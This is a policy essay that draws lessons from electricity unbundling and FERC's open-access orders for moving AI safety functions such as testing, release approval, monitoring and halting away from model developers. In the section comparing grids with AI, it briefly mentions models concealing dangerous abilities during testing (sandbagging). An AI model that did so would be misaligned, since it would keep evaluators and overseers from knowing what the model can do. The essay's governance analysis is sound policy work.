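# What Electricity Unbundling Teaches About Separating AI Safety Functions from Model Developers

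## How power grids are run and which AI safety functions could be separated

Electricity unbundling separates the operation of power lines from the generation and sale of power. Until the early 1990s, one company did both in many countries. It owned power plants and the high-voltage wires that carried their output, so rival generators had to ask it to let them use its wires. Starting in the 1990s, regulators in the United States and Europe took control of the wires away from such companies, to varying degrees, because a company that controls the wires can favour its own plants.

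AI developers seem to be in a similar position. The company that builds and sells a model usually also decides what counts as safe, tests the model, approves its release and monitors its use. Some people want to move part of this work to bodies the developer does not control. The electricity industry has about thirty years of experience with this kind of separation, but every lesson drawn from it for AI is an inference, and some of those inferences are weak.

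### From power plant to customer

Electricity reaches a customer in four stages. Generation turns fuel, sunlight, wind or falling water into electricity. Transmission moves it over long distances at high voltage to reduce losses. Distribution carries it the last few miles at lower voltage, and retail covers its sale to customers, including contracts, meters and bills. A company is called a vertically integrated utility if it owns both power plants and the wires that carry its own and its rivals' electricity.

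The stages differ in how much competition they allow. *Electricity 101* (2020), a primer from the research institute Resources for the Future, classes transmission and distribution as natural monopolies, meaning services with such high fixed costs that one provider can serve a region more cheaply than two. But several companies can own power plants, and several can sell to households, as long as they can all use the same wires.

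A power grid also needs a system operator to keep supply and demand in balance. Storing electricity in bulk has always been expensive, so plants must produce about as much at every moment as customers are using. The operator forecasts demand, decides which plants run, and tells them to raise or lower output as demand changes. The grid's frequency, the number of cycles its alternating current completes each second, shows how well supply matches demand. American operators hold it near 60. *Physical characteristics of energy*, from the US think tank R Street, notes that large deviations bring brownouts and blackouts, and the US Department of Energy (DOE) warns of lasting physical damage when supply falls short and the frequency drops. The United States has more than 60 system operators, and some are ordinary utilities.

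Nobody can trace electricity from a particular plant to a particular customer. RFF compares the grid to a pool into which several people pour water. "Carrying" a rival's power therefore just means that the rival feeds in some power, its customer takes out the same amount, and the operator keeps the total in balance. Balancing the total gives the operator considerable authority over every plant on the system, so an operator that owns plants gives orders to its competitors.

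### Why an owner of plants and wires turns a rival away

For a long time, the utilities that owned transmission lines had few competitors they could mistreat. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US interstate transmission and wholesale power, explains why in *Promoting Wholesale Competition Through Open Access Non-Discriminatory Transmission Services by Public Utilities* (1996). Through the 1960s, bigger plants made cheaper power, and large integrated companies were the ones that could afford them. Those economies of scale ran out in the 1970s. A 1978 law then required utilities to buy from certain independent plants, and better gas turbines made small plants competitive. By FERC's figures, a new gas plant could supply power for 3 to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour or a little less, compared with 4 to 7 cents for the large coal plants of the previous decade and 9 to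 15 cents for the nuclear ones. Producers other than traditional utilities supplied 10 percent of US electricity in 1993, up from 4 percent in 1985, and all of these new producers needed to use lines that someone else owned.

An invented example, with costs inside FERC's ranges, shows what the owner of the wires stood to lose. A town uses 100 megawatts around the clock, or 100,000 kilowatt-hours every hour. The local utility supplies it from a coal plant that costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to run, and charges the town 6 cents. An independent gas plant has costs of 4 cents and offers the town power at 4.5 cents. The utility collects a regulated fee of 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour for the use of its wires, whoever supplies the town.

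The utility keeps the fee either way, but if it carries the gas plant's power, it loses its margin of 1 cent, which comes to $1,000 an hour or about $8.8 million a year. If it refuses, the town pays 1.5 cents more than it needed to, about $13 million a year, and a 5-cent plant supplies power that a 4-cent plant could have supplied. The utility has even more reason to refuse if it owes debt on the coal plant, since it must pay that debt whether or not the plant runs.

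The example depends on the fee being regulated. If the utility could set its own fee, it would earn more by letting the cheaper plant run and charging heavily for the wires. The town was already paying 6.3 cents in all, so the utility could add up to 2 cents to the ordinary fee, twice its own margin on coal, before the gas plant lost money on the deal. DOE's *Electricity Transmission Access* (1991) makes the general point that an integrated company has a particular motive to block rivals when regulation limits what it can charge for transmission. If regulators cap the price of access without requiring the company to grant it, the abuse shifts from overcharging to refusing access, delaying it or raising technical objections.

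Looser price control can let a utility charge so much for the use of its wires that worthwhile plants don't get built. DOE works through a case with five possible independent plants of 100 megawatts each, whose costs run from 6.2 to 7.0 cents per kilowatt-hour, and buyers who will pay 7.35 cents. At a wires fee of 0.3 cents, all five plants can sell, and the utility would collect $1,500 an hour. The utility insists on 0.6 cents because it then collects $1,800 an hour, even though only the three cheapest plants get built.

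Real companies behaved in both ways. Otter Tail Power sold electricity at retail in 465 of the 510 towns in its area of Minnesota and the Dakotas. When the citizens of Elbow Lake and Hankinson voted to set up municipal systems, Otter Tail refused to sell them wholesale power or carry anyone else's power to them. Elbow Lake built its own plant. Hankinson gave up and renewed the company's franchise. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that Otter Tail had broken antitrust law, although three of the seven justices who took part would have left such refusals to the power regulator. According to DOE, Utah Power & Light refused to carry power for north-western utilities that wanted to sell it cheaply in the south-west. It bought the power itself and resold it there at a markup. Most of the profit went towards lowering the bills of its own retail customers in Utah, so the people best placed to object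 locally benefited from the practice. These two cases show that the motive was real, but not how often companies acted on it.

### Five degrees of separation

Regulators have responded to this conflict of interest by separating the plants from the wires to different degrees. Pollitt (2011), in *Lessons from the History of Independent System Operators in the Energy Sector*, sorts the world's transmission systems into five models. The steps below add rules inside a single company, which he does not count as a separate model, and merge his variants of independent operation.

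1. Full integration: one company owns and runs both plants and wires, as the traditional utility did.
2. Internal walls, or functional unbundling: the company keeps everything, but separate staff run the grid, transmission has its own published price, and the company's power traders see only the grid information that rivals see. FERC chose this form in 1996.
3. A legally separate subsidiary: the wires go into a company with its own management, and the parent still owns it. In 2011 the French grid company RTE stood in this relation to the generator EDF. European law allows a strict version, the independent transmission operator (ITO).
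4. An independent system operator (ISO): utilities keep title to their wires, but a body that owns neither wires nor plants controls them. PJM, in the eastern United States, served 51 million people on this model by Pollitt's count.
5. Separate ownership, or ownership unbundling: no company may control both the grid and generation or supply. National Grid, which owned and ran the English and Welsh transmission system when Pollitt wrote, could not invest in British generation or retail.

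Only separate ownership removes a utility's motive to favor its own power plants. With internal walls or a separate subsidiary, the parent company's profit still depends on its plants, so these arrangements rely on rules to prevent favoritism. An independent operator removes most of the utility's ability to favor its plants, because the utility no longer decides whose power flows.

These forms of separation don't follow a strict order, because operation of the grid and ownership of the wires can be separated independently. National Grid owned and ran the wires in England and Wales, and also ran the Scottish system over wires that others owned. In Chile and Argentina, Pollitt found that one company operated the system and another owned the wires, and that both were independent of the generators. Regulators also didn't usually start with the most complete separation. *The Effects of Vertical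 Separation and Competition* (Pollitt, Sadeghi and Triebs, 2024) traces how the United States moved from access rules in 1992 to functional separation in 1996 and separation of control in 1999, while largely leaving ownership of the wires alone.

### Six AI safety functions

In this report, a safety function is one separable task in keeping AI models safe. Six of them matter for the comparison. The best single account of how developers describe these tasks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management. The paper grades the published safety policies, or "frameworks", of twelve developers against 65 criteria.

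- Setting standards means deciding how much risk is acceptable and what evidence would show it; developers write most of their own thresholds, although the EU's Code of Practice sets criteria for the frameworks and California requires large developers to publish theirs.
- Testing looks for dangerous abilities and for weak safeguards, and the developer's own staff do most of it, sometimes alongside outsiders whom the developer lets in.
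- Release approval is the decision that a model may go to users, and American and European developers generally make it for themselves.
- Monitoring in use falls to the developer as long as the model runs on its servers, and to whoever runs the model once anyone can download it.
- Incident investigation usually begins with the developer, which holds the records and so controls much of what others learn.
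- Halting a system is also, in the first instance, the developer's decision.

Most developers are therefore close to fully integrated. Their internal separation is also weak, at least on paper. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve companies overall scores from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as a pause in development, and do not make clear who has the final say or a veto.

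These grades apply to companies' documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The benchmark also comes from aviation, nuclear power and other industries with decades of practice. But outsiders have little besides the documents to go on. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, though the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Such fines presumably also give companies some reason to promise less.

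### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Writers on AI governance have drawn on the history of electricity before, mostly its first decades. They discuss the deaths from overhead wires in 1880s New York, which led the city to force the lines underground; Edison's use of those deaths to campaign against his competitors' alternating current; the fire insurers who wrote early wiring codes; and Britain's national grid under public ownership. Their lessons concern how accidents make regulation possible, who exploits that opportunity, and how much early experts shape later standards. They rarely discuss the break-up of integrated utilities, and no one seems to have published an attempt to apply it in full to AI. The table below is therefore a proposal, and its third column matters as much as its second.

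| On the grid | Nearest counterpart in AI | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Generating and selling power | Building models and selling their use | Well: this is the business whose profits create the conflict |
| Transmission wires | The access to models, records and computing power that an outside tester needs | Badly: there is no shared network, and each developer holds its own |
| Rival generators | People whom a model could harm | Badly: rivals know when they have lost a sale |
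| Reliability standards | Safety standards | Partly: the grid's standards rest on settled physics |
| Checks before a plant connects | Testing and release approval | Partly: a model's abilities are harder to establish |
| Balancing supply and demand | Monitoring in use | Loosely: no single reading corresponds to frequency |
| Inquiry after a blackout | Incident investigation | Well, if the investigator can get the records |
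| Ordering a plant off the grid | Halting a system | Partly: nobody can recall a downloaded model |

The two cases differ most in purpose. Unbundling protected rival generators, and regulators wanted it because they expected competition to lower prices. FERC expected its 1996 rule to save $3.8 to $5.4 billion a year, which it could estimate because the costs of cheap and expensive plants are known. Separating AI safety functions from developers would protect third parties from harm. The benefit would mostly be prevented accidents, for which no comparable data exist. A finding that unbundling lowered or raised the cost of power therefore provides little direct evidence about whether separate testing would make models safer.

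The change of purpose also changes who enforces the rules. A generator that cannot get its power to market knows it at once, has money at stake, employs engineers who can argue the point, and may file a complaint with FERC. Elbow Lake had far fewer resources, but it still went to the federal regulator and won a connection to Otter Tail's lines. The people an unsafe model might injure do not know who they are until the injury happens, and they cannot tell that somebody cut a test short. An AI overseer would therefore have to look for violations itself, whereas electricity regulators could rely on complaints from the injured side. A developer's conflict of interest is probably harder to detect than Otter Tail's, but also less pure, because a serious accident would lose it customers and might bring lawsuits, while Otter Tail gained from every refusal that went unpunished.

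Another difference is that grid operators can predict the effects of a failure. The physics of a grid is well understood and its condition can be measured at any instant, so an engineer can calculate beforehand what the loss of a given plant will do. Nobody can yet do this for a new AI model. Stelling and colleagues are concerned that abilities may appear suddenly, perhaps before safeguards exist, and that a system might conceal a dangerous ability during testing, which researchers call sandbagging. A turbine's owner may hide problems from an inspector, but the turbine does not run differently during an inspection. Some harms from AI might also be irreversible, which would rule out learning slowly from accidents, as older industries did to become safe. These problems make a developer's assurances harder to accept on trust, but they also make an outsider who knows less about the model a less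 obvious replacement.

Finally, the wires were a natural monopoly and a distinct set of assets. A region needs one grid and one body to balance it, so the only choice was who that body should be. Several organisations, by contrast, could test the same AI model, and together they might catch more problems than one would, though an order to halt probably does need a single authority behind it. Some safety work is also harder to separate from the product than a transmission line is from a power plant. Developers build some safeguards into the model through further training, and an outside body could not take over that work without taking over part of the model's development. The six functions therefore exclude this work, which stays with the developer. They cover setting rules for the finished system, judging it, monitoring it and stopping it, and each could be assigned separately to one of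 the five distances from the developer.

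## The case for keeping safety functions inside the developer

The mildest remedy for a developer's conflict of interest is to separate safety work from sales within the company. The developer keeps all six safety functions but assigns them to people who do not sell the model and whom the sellers cannot overrule. Someone who does not trust companies very much can still favour this remedy if they think outsiders would do the work worse.

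The main reason to keep safety functions inside the developer is that much safety work is part of making the model. Suppose a developer tests a half-trained model and finds it gives better instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen than expected. The safety staff can ask the training staff to remove certain documents from the data, train the model to refuse such requests, or filter its answers. They then test again, perhaps more than once, to see whether the change worked. If a separate body took over the testing, the developer would still build the safeguards. But if the builders need test results after each change, that body would either delay the training or become part of it.

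Insiders also know more about the model. A tester who simply asks it for something dangerous may conclude that it cannot help, when further training, better prompts or extra software would have brought the ability out. This work is called elicitation, and knowing the model well makes it easier. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 percent for its account of its elicitation methods, but five of the twelve companies they graded scored zero, so being an insider does not guarantee a good test. Developers also have little to hand over yet for the risk that people lose control of an AI system. The median score for safeguards against that risk was 6 percent, and companies mostly described research plans. Inspectors cannot check methods that do not exist yet, and the people who develop them will probably work closely with the models.

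An internal safety team can also act faster than an outside body. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it as soon as its staff see something wrong. An outside body would have to hear about the problem, obtain the evidence and issue an order, which the same staff would then carry out.

These are good reasons to believe insiders can act, but whether they will depends on who appoints them, who can dismiss them and who makes the final decision on a release.

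### What developers have set up

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has one of the more elaborate arrangements. Under its policy of May 2025, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided with the chief executive whether training and deployment could go ahead, and made sure the policy had enough resources. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, sits outside the board. Anthropic consulted the Trust on changes to the policy and, before each deployment, sent it the decision and the report on safeguards. This consultation gave the Trust no veto, and the chief executive and the officer made the final decision. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, expected the Trust to gain power over time until it could set the company's course.

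OpenAI relies on an internal Safety Advisory Group to review test results and recommend what to do. Management may decide without the group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse management's decisions.

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors, who were supposed to serve a non-profit mission, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with them. Within days Altman returned and the board was replaced. Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, concludes that a safety-minded board needs protected allies further down the company. As he described OpenAI in 2024, the chief executive appointed the advisory group and its membership rotated every year. The board learned about dangerous abilities through that group, so it relied on the chief executive's appointees for information it needed to oversee him.

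Caputo models his remedy on American independent agencies. The president cannot dismiss the governors of the Federal Reserve without cause, their 14-year terms are staggered, and the Fed is funded by interest on its own securities instead of congressional appropriations. Caputo would give members of internal safety teams similar protection against removal, have the board ratify their appointment, and pay them from a fund that does not depend on the company's growth. He accepts that this would slow decisions and thinks outside regulation would still be necessary.

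The proposal addresses the right weakness, but the protection would have a weaker legal basis inside a company. A statute limits a president's power to remove a central banker, and only Congress can repeal it, although American courts had begun to narrow such protections before Caputo wrote. A safety officer's protection would rest on company documents, which whoever controls the company can usually change. OpenAI's directors had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive and still lost their seats. To hold under pressure, the protection would probably have to be a licence condition or a term in a contract with an outside party.

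Most developers have not reached this problem. The study by Stelling and colleagues, first published in December 2025 and since revised, grades risk governance separately as one of four equally weighted parts. The researchers used a checklist to score each criterion from 0 (no mention) to 100 percent, and they scored the wording "may" lower than "will". One researcher graded the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency. The median governance score was 20 percent, and scores ranged from 7 to 49 percent, with Anthropic the highest. The table lists the criteria most relevant to independence. Naver is a South Korean internet company, and G42 is an AI company from the United Arab Emirates. SaferAI, which ran the study, had helped write G42's framework, so G42's high scores deserve some caution.

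| Safeguard | Highest score | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Executive in charge of risk | Anthropic, 75% | Eight of twelve score zero |
| Standing advisory group on risk | OpenAI, 90% | Meta and Naver follow with 25% |
| Board committee for risk | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Nine score 10% or less |
| Oversight body outside the board | Anthropic, 75% | Ten score zero |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven score zero |
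| Outside audit of compliance | G42, 90% | Anthropic scores 75%, for checks on procedure only |

A company that copied the best provision on every governance criterion would score 75 percent, the highest such score in any part of the study. Stelling and colleagues suggest that banks, nuclear operators and airlines developed these methods long ago and that AI developers have not adopted them. If so, the current state of internal governance is weak evidence against keeping safety functions inside the developer, because hardly anyone has tried it properly. It is harder to excuse that all twelve companies scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, since that commitment would be a small burden and would help an honest company prove its honesty.

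### The internal walls of 1996

American electricity regulators seriously tried separating functions within utilities. FERC's Order 888, issued in 1996, imposed three requirements on about 166 utilities that owned or ran transmission lines.

A utility had to use its own wires on the same terms it offered everyone else. It filed a tariff, a public schedule of services and conditions, and its traders had to buy transmission under that tariff for all new wholesale deals. If the utility wrote a slow procedure for reserving capacity, its own traders had to follow it too. The utility also had to state separate prices for generation, transmission and the supporting services that keep a grid stable, so that it could not hide an inflated charge for the wires in a bundled price. Its traders had to get their information about the grid from the same electronic network as their rivals.

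FERC's companion rule, *Open Access Same-Time Information System and Standards of Conduct* (1996), or Order 889, set up that network and the rules for staff. Utilities had to post on the internet how much transmission capacity was free and what it cost. Grid operators and traders had to work separately, and traders lost any special access to the control room. A Virginia utility asked whether operators could tell traders informally about the state of the grid and post the information afterwards. FERC refused, because rivals would always hear later and nobody could enforce such a rule. Utilities also had to publish the names of staff who moved between the two departments. Traders could still tell operators about deals they planned, which operators needed to know, but operators could not pass private information back. In an emergency, operators could do whatever was needed to keep power flowing,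 if they reported any breach of the rules within 24 hours.

FERC estimated that the posting and record-keeping would cost about $190,000 a year for each of 140 companies, or $27 million in all, compared with expected savings of several billion dollars. The cost estimate does not include dividing the staff.

FERC separated the people who sold power from the people who ran the grid, but it let the same staff keep operating both the power plants and the wires. Utilities had argued that separating those two operations would endanger reliability, much as developers might argue that testing belongs with training. By analogy, an AI company could keep its testers alongside its training staff but separate the people who judge a release from the people who profit from it.

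Other parts of the grid design apply less well to AI developers. The grid rules kept information from traders, whereas safety staff need all the information the product side has. Safety staff are threatened by deadlines, budgets and the possibility of dismissal, so Caputo's protections are closer to what they need than FERC's posting rules. The shared tariff has no good equivalent. It gave a utility a selfish reason to set good terms, because its own traders and their rivals wanted the same service and bad terms hurt both. But a developer that sets itself a lax safety standard does not suffer most of the resulting harm.

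Many commenters on the draft of Order 888 wanted FERC to go further than internal walls and require utilities to move their wires into separate companies or sell them. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department recommended independent operators, which they expected to be easier to police than internal walls and cheaper than a forced sale across the industry. Utilities replied that restructuring would be wasteful and that FERC had no legal power to order a sale. FERC based its decision on the lack of evidence that internal walls would fail, rather than on the legal point. Without such evidence, it said, it would not impose something more intrusive and possibly more expensive. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted more separation, when there was little evidence from electricity that could have met it. There was some evidence from gas pipelines, whose staff rules were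 the model for the electricity rules, and an association of paper companies complained of favouritism there. FERC promised to watch the results and to reconsider if the walls proved inadequate.

### What FERC had found by 1999

FERC reconsidered within four years. In Order 2000, issued in December 1999, it concluded that utilities still had opportunities to discriminate and that separating functions within a utility might not be an adequate remedy.

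In formal orders, FERC had found serious problems with separation or information sharing at at least four utilities. For example, PacifiCorp had failed to keep its traders and grid staff apart, and Wisconsin Power & Light had given its own traders undue preference. FERC's staff had also confirmed breaches of the conduct rules in a number of cases. These findings, from three years and 166 utilities, do not show that violations were widespread, and FERC itself wrote that it was not accusing particular companies of bad faith.

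Customers told FERC about much more. In July 1999 the city of Clarksdale, Mississippi, tried to buy 20 megawatts from a neighbouring supplier. Entergy, which ran the wires, refused because it had posted zero free capacity. Clarksdale complained, and the next day Entergy posted 1,700 megawatts, but by then the supplier had sold the power to someone else. In another case American Electric Power, which was responsible for the security of the regional grid, cut off a delivery to an Indiana municipal agency and told the agency seven minutes later, too late for it to find a substitute at the market price of $35 per megawatt-hour. The agency bought emergency power from American Electric Power at $100 instead. The customers' group that reported this allowed that the company might have acted properly, but objected that the same company cut the delivery and sold the replacement.

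The utilities attributed the complaints to honest mistakes under complicated new rules, a shortage of transmission capacity, and the priority that the rules gave to their established local customers. Duke listed formal complaints in which FERC had cleared the company concerned. Entergy pointed out that its accusers were competitors with their own reasons to accuse it. It also argued that investors would be unlikely to propose 20,000 megawatts of new plants in its region, as they were doing, if they thought the market was rigged. Florida Power thought it was far too early to conclude that separation within a company had failed.

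FERC still gave weight to the unproved complaints. Customers feared retaliation from a company whose wires they needed, cases were slow and expensive, and a ruling could not recover a sale when the opportunity had lasted only an afternoon. Even where the facts were clear, an investigator often could not tell whether a utility had acted for technical reasons or to help its traders. Suspicion alone also caused harm, because some companies withheld operating data from grid operators for fear that it would reach the operators' sales colleagues. The rules separating grid staff from sales staff needed constant enforcement, which drew the regulator into the details of who could speak to whom inside a private company.

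Part of this reasoning is flawed. If many complaints show that abuse is common and few complaints show that the victims are afraid, no record could have cleared the utilities. The utilities' defence was also flawed, because a lack of complaints proves good conduct only where somebody would have noticed bad conduct. The evidence does not establish how often utilities cheated, but it does show that after three years of detailed rules and public data, the regulator often could not tell cheating from error. The regulator responded by asking, but not requiring, utilities to hand the running of the grid to independent regional bodies.

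An AI regulator relying on internal walls would probably know less than FERC did, because no outsider would be watching a developer's tests as Clarksdale watched Entergy's posted figure. This lack of information most weakens the case for internal release approval, where a few people make a judgement and an honest reason for going ahead may look the same on paper as a commercial one. It matters less for testing during training or an emergency halt, where closeness and speed are valuable and an outsider can examine the log afterwards, as FERC planned to do with grid emergencies.

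### Anthropic's pause commitments

An AI developer can undo its own internal safety arrangements, which the companies subject to FERC's separation rules could not do. In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed its commitments to pause even if competitors did not. It had earlier promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Stelling and colleagues ranked Anthropic first in their study, but they graded the version of the policy that preceded this change.

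Unlike some companies, Anthropic published its reasoning at length. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards when it revised its framework in 2025, and Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either change. In Anthropic's case, they point to the argument that overly rigid commitments can distort the assessment of risk. Presumably, if a finding of danger automatically stops the company's work, everyone involved has a reason not to find any. Anthropic had already made an argument from competition in its 2025 policy, where it wrote that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, since its own contribution to the total risk would then be small. It said that it would then admit how high the overall risk was and press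 the US government to act.

Stelling and colleagues report that some researchers fear clauses like this one could weaken standards across the industry. If each company measures itself against the others, one company's lower standard gives the rest a reason to follow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues instead that fixed thresholds put a careful company at a disadvantage when its competitors are careless.

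Both points are plausible, and FERC faced a version of them in 1996. A utility that opened its transmission lines to competitors while its neighbours kept theirs closed would have lost business. FERC therefore imposed the same minimum terms on every utility under its authority at once. Publicly owned and cooperative utilities were mostly outside that authority, so FERC required any that wanted to use the open lines to offer comparable access to their own. A utility that found the rules too burdensome could not exempt itself, but it could apply for a waiver.

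Anthropic's argument from competition therefore counts against internal walls that one company builds alone, but much less against walls that every developer must maintain. Even this mildest form of separation would need an outside body with the power to impose the walls on developers, inspect them and refuse waivers.

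## The case for an independent operator that owns no models

When FERC lost confidence in functional separation within utilities in 1999, it favoured having an independent operator run the transmission lines while utilities kept ownership, rather than forcing utilities to sell them. The AI equivalent would leave the models, and the money they earn, with the companies that built them, but give some safety decisions to a body that neither owns nor sells models.

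One argument for an independent operator that owns no models is that ownership does harm mainly through the decisions that come with it. Otter Tail could refuse Elbow Lake access because it decided who used its lines. Another is that control is easier to transfer than property. Pollitt points out that American state regulators must approve a transfer of transmission lines and may be more willing to approve a transfer of their operation. He also thinks Bosnia and Herzegovina chose an independent operator partly to avoid a politically difficult sale of lines between parts of the country. An AI developer would presumably still resist losing a release decision, but less than it would resist losing its models.

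### Running lines that belong to someone else

A utility that joins an independent system operator signs an agreement with it. The utility repairs its lines and collects a regulated return on them. Its staff usually still open and close the switches, but on the operator's instructions.

The day before delivery, the owners of power plants tell the operator how much they can produce and at what price. The operator forecasts demand and works out the cheapest combination of plants that can meet it without overloading the lines. On the day, it repeats the calculation about every five minutes and sends each plant a new output level. An owner may commit a plant to run regardless of price, but the operator can still order the plant to reduce output if the lines cannot carry the power.

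The operator also puts a price on congestion. Suppose a city uses 500 megawatts. Distant plants can supply power at $20 per megawatt-hour, but the line into the city carries only 300 megawatts. Inside the city, a 220-megawatt plant can supply power at $50 per megawatt-hour and an older plant at $60. The operator takes 300 megawatts from the distant plants and the other 200 from the cheaper city plant. It then sets the price in each place at the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there. That is $20 at the distant plants and $50 in the city. The $30 difference is the value of being able to carry one more megawatt-hour into the city.

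Suppose the owner of the $50 plant also runs the line and says it can safely carry only 250 megawatts. The $60 plant has to start, and the price in the city rises to $60. The owner earns an extra $10 on each of 220 megawatt-hours, or $2,200 an hour, and the only evidence against it is a disputed engineering judgement. An independent operator has to make the same kind of judgement but gains nothing by setting the limit too low.

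Over the longer term, the operator's planners look for places where the lines won't be able to carry enough power, and they list new lines worth building. Utilities or other companies build them, and customers pay through their transmission charges. A utility with a plant in the congested city would have had a reason to leave a new line into that city off the list. By Pollitt's figures, PJM controlled about 56,500 miles of transmission line around 2010, in an area with 165,000 megawatts of power plants.

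### What FERC required in Order 2000

In Order 2000, FERC set four minimum characteristics for a regional transmission organization (RTO), its name for an independent operator that meets federal criteria. Companies that trade in the market must not control the RTO. The RTO must cover a region large enough for trade to bring benefits, and it must have operational authority over the lines there. It must also be responsible for short-term reliability, which means keeping the system stable from moment to moment and acting when something goes wrong. FERC thus gave the same body both the power to run the grid and the responsibility for keeping it running.

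The order also listed eight minimum functions:

1. Administer the tariff and decide requests for service.
2. Manage congestion through market prices.
3. Deal with parallel flows, which arise because electricity spreads over every available path, including lines that the buyer and seller never arranged to use.
4. Make sure that somebody supplies reserves and other supporting services.
5. Calculate how much capacity is free and publish it.
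6. Monitor the market for abuse and design flaws.
7. Plan new lines and upgrades.
8. Coordinate with neighbouring regions.

Several of these jobs address complaints that FERC had been hearing. After Clarksdale lost a purchase because of the capacity figure Entergy posted, customers had reason to want someone else to do the fifth job. FERC wanted a body that owned no plants to produce the figure, rather than just a better auditor to check Entergy's.

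### Why utilities could stay out, or leave

FERC required utilities that did not yet belong to an approved operator to file, by October 2000, either a plan to join one or an explanation of what prevented them. It did not order them to join. The Federal Power Act directs FERC to promote voluntary coordination among utilities, so a compulsory scheme would have meant years in court. Several state governments, especially in the South-East, also did not want to lose authority over their utilities. FERC offered better returns instead, and in 2005 Congress told it to reward utilities that joined. The usual reward became an extra half percentage point on the utility's permitted return on equity. Independent operators now serve roughly two-thirds of American electricity demand, but most of the South-East has not joined one.

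Members can also leave. In a case brought by utilities in PJM, a federal appeals court held in 2002 that the law FERC relied on did not let it require approval before a utility withdrew. A departing utility still needs FERC to accept the tariff that replaces the operator's, and it normally owes the operator money. Even so, Louisville Gas & Electric left the Midwestern operator, MISO, in 2006, and FirstEnergy moved its Ohio lines from MISO to PJM in 2011.

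The possibility that members will leave probably affects an operator even when none do. The operator recovers the cost of its control rooms and software from the users of its members' lines. When a large member leaves, the remaining users pay more, which gives other members a reason to follow, and the grid becomes harder to run because the operator no longer controls part of the region. An operator therefore has some reason to avoid decisions that its largest members would strongly oppose, such as who pays for a new line. It is hard to establish how often this has changed a decision, because members who get their way by threatening to leave don't show up in a count of departures.

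The same weakness would be worse for AI if participation were optional. A utility that withdraws its lines from an operator's system still has to connect to that system, whereas a developer that left a voluntary safety scheme could keep selling its model everywhere.

### Private verifiers or government examiners

None of the main AI proposals copies an independent system operator, but several would give testing to a body that owns no models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorise private bodies to certify developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models. Developers that opted in and met a heightened standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. Ball wants several such bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and methods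 of checking. Like FERC's extra half a percentage point, the legal protection rewards a company for accepting oversight that it could refuse.

Ball held a fellowship at Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs). Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a version in which government decides what outcomes count as safe, and competing IVOs examine the models directly with their own tools. Fathom would make the scheme voluntary for ordinary harms to people and property but compulsory for catastrophic dangers. Virginia ordered a study in April 2026, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot the next month.

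The obvious objection is that hardly anyone is ready to do this work. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favour of IVOs, concedes that adequate tests do not exist yet and that the best independent testers are a few small groups that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. It treats this as a reason to license private verifiers, because a licensed industry would attract money and talent. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly criticises OpenAI's June blueprint for relying on audits and evaluations of severe risks that require methods nobody has yet developed.

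*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also starts from the lack of a healthy market of verifiers but reaches the opposite conclusion, that government should conduct all examinations at first. Once a regulator certified that there was enough private capacity for a given type of risk, each developer would face one government examination and one by an independent verification organization (IVO) of its choice. In the last phase, the developer would choose one IVO and the government would assign another. Government would always do some of the examining itself, so that its staff could repeat the IVOs' work and catch mistakes.

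ARI has the stronger argument for the next few years. The chance that an industry will grow justifies funding it, but not depending on it before it has grown. However, ARI's plan relies on the government hiring scarce experts quickly, and ARI accepts that federal staff probably could not examine every developer continuously as the number of models grows.

### Who sets the standard and who can stop a release

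A tester has little influence if the developer writes the test's pass mark. Under OpenAI's blueprint, as Fathom describes it, the developer would hire its own auditor, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, would set only the audit method. Anthropic's policy framework, also from June 2026, would have CAISI set the safety outcomes. ARI would have the regulator raise a federal minimum on a fixed cycle and never let the margin of safety fall below an earlier level. Under its proposal, a private verifier could check whether a developer follows its framework, but government would always judge whether the framework is good enough.

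The proposals differ even more on the power to stop a model. OpenAI would give government only an advisory role. Under the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, CAISI would license IVOs. An IVO that found an imminent threat would notify the US attorney general and those of participating states, who could ask a court to intervene. The draft would also have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought the override would make it do more harm than good.

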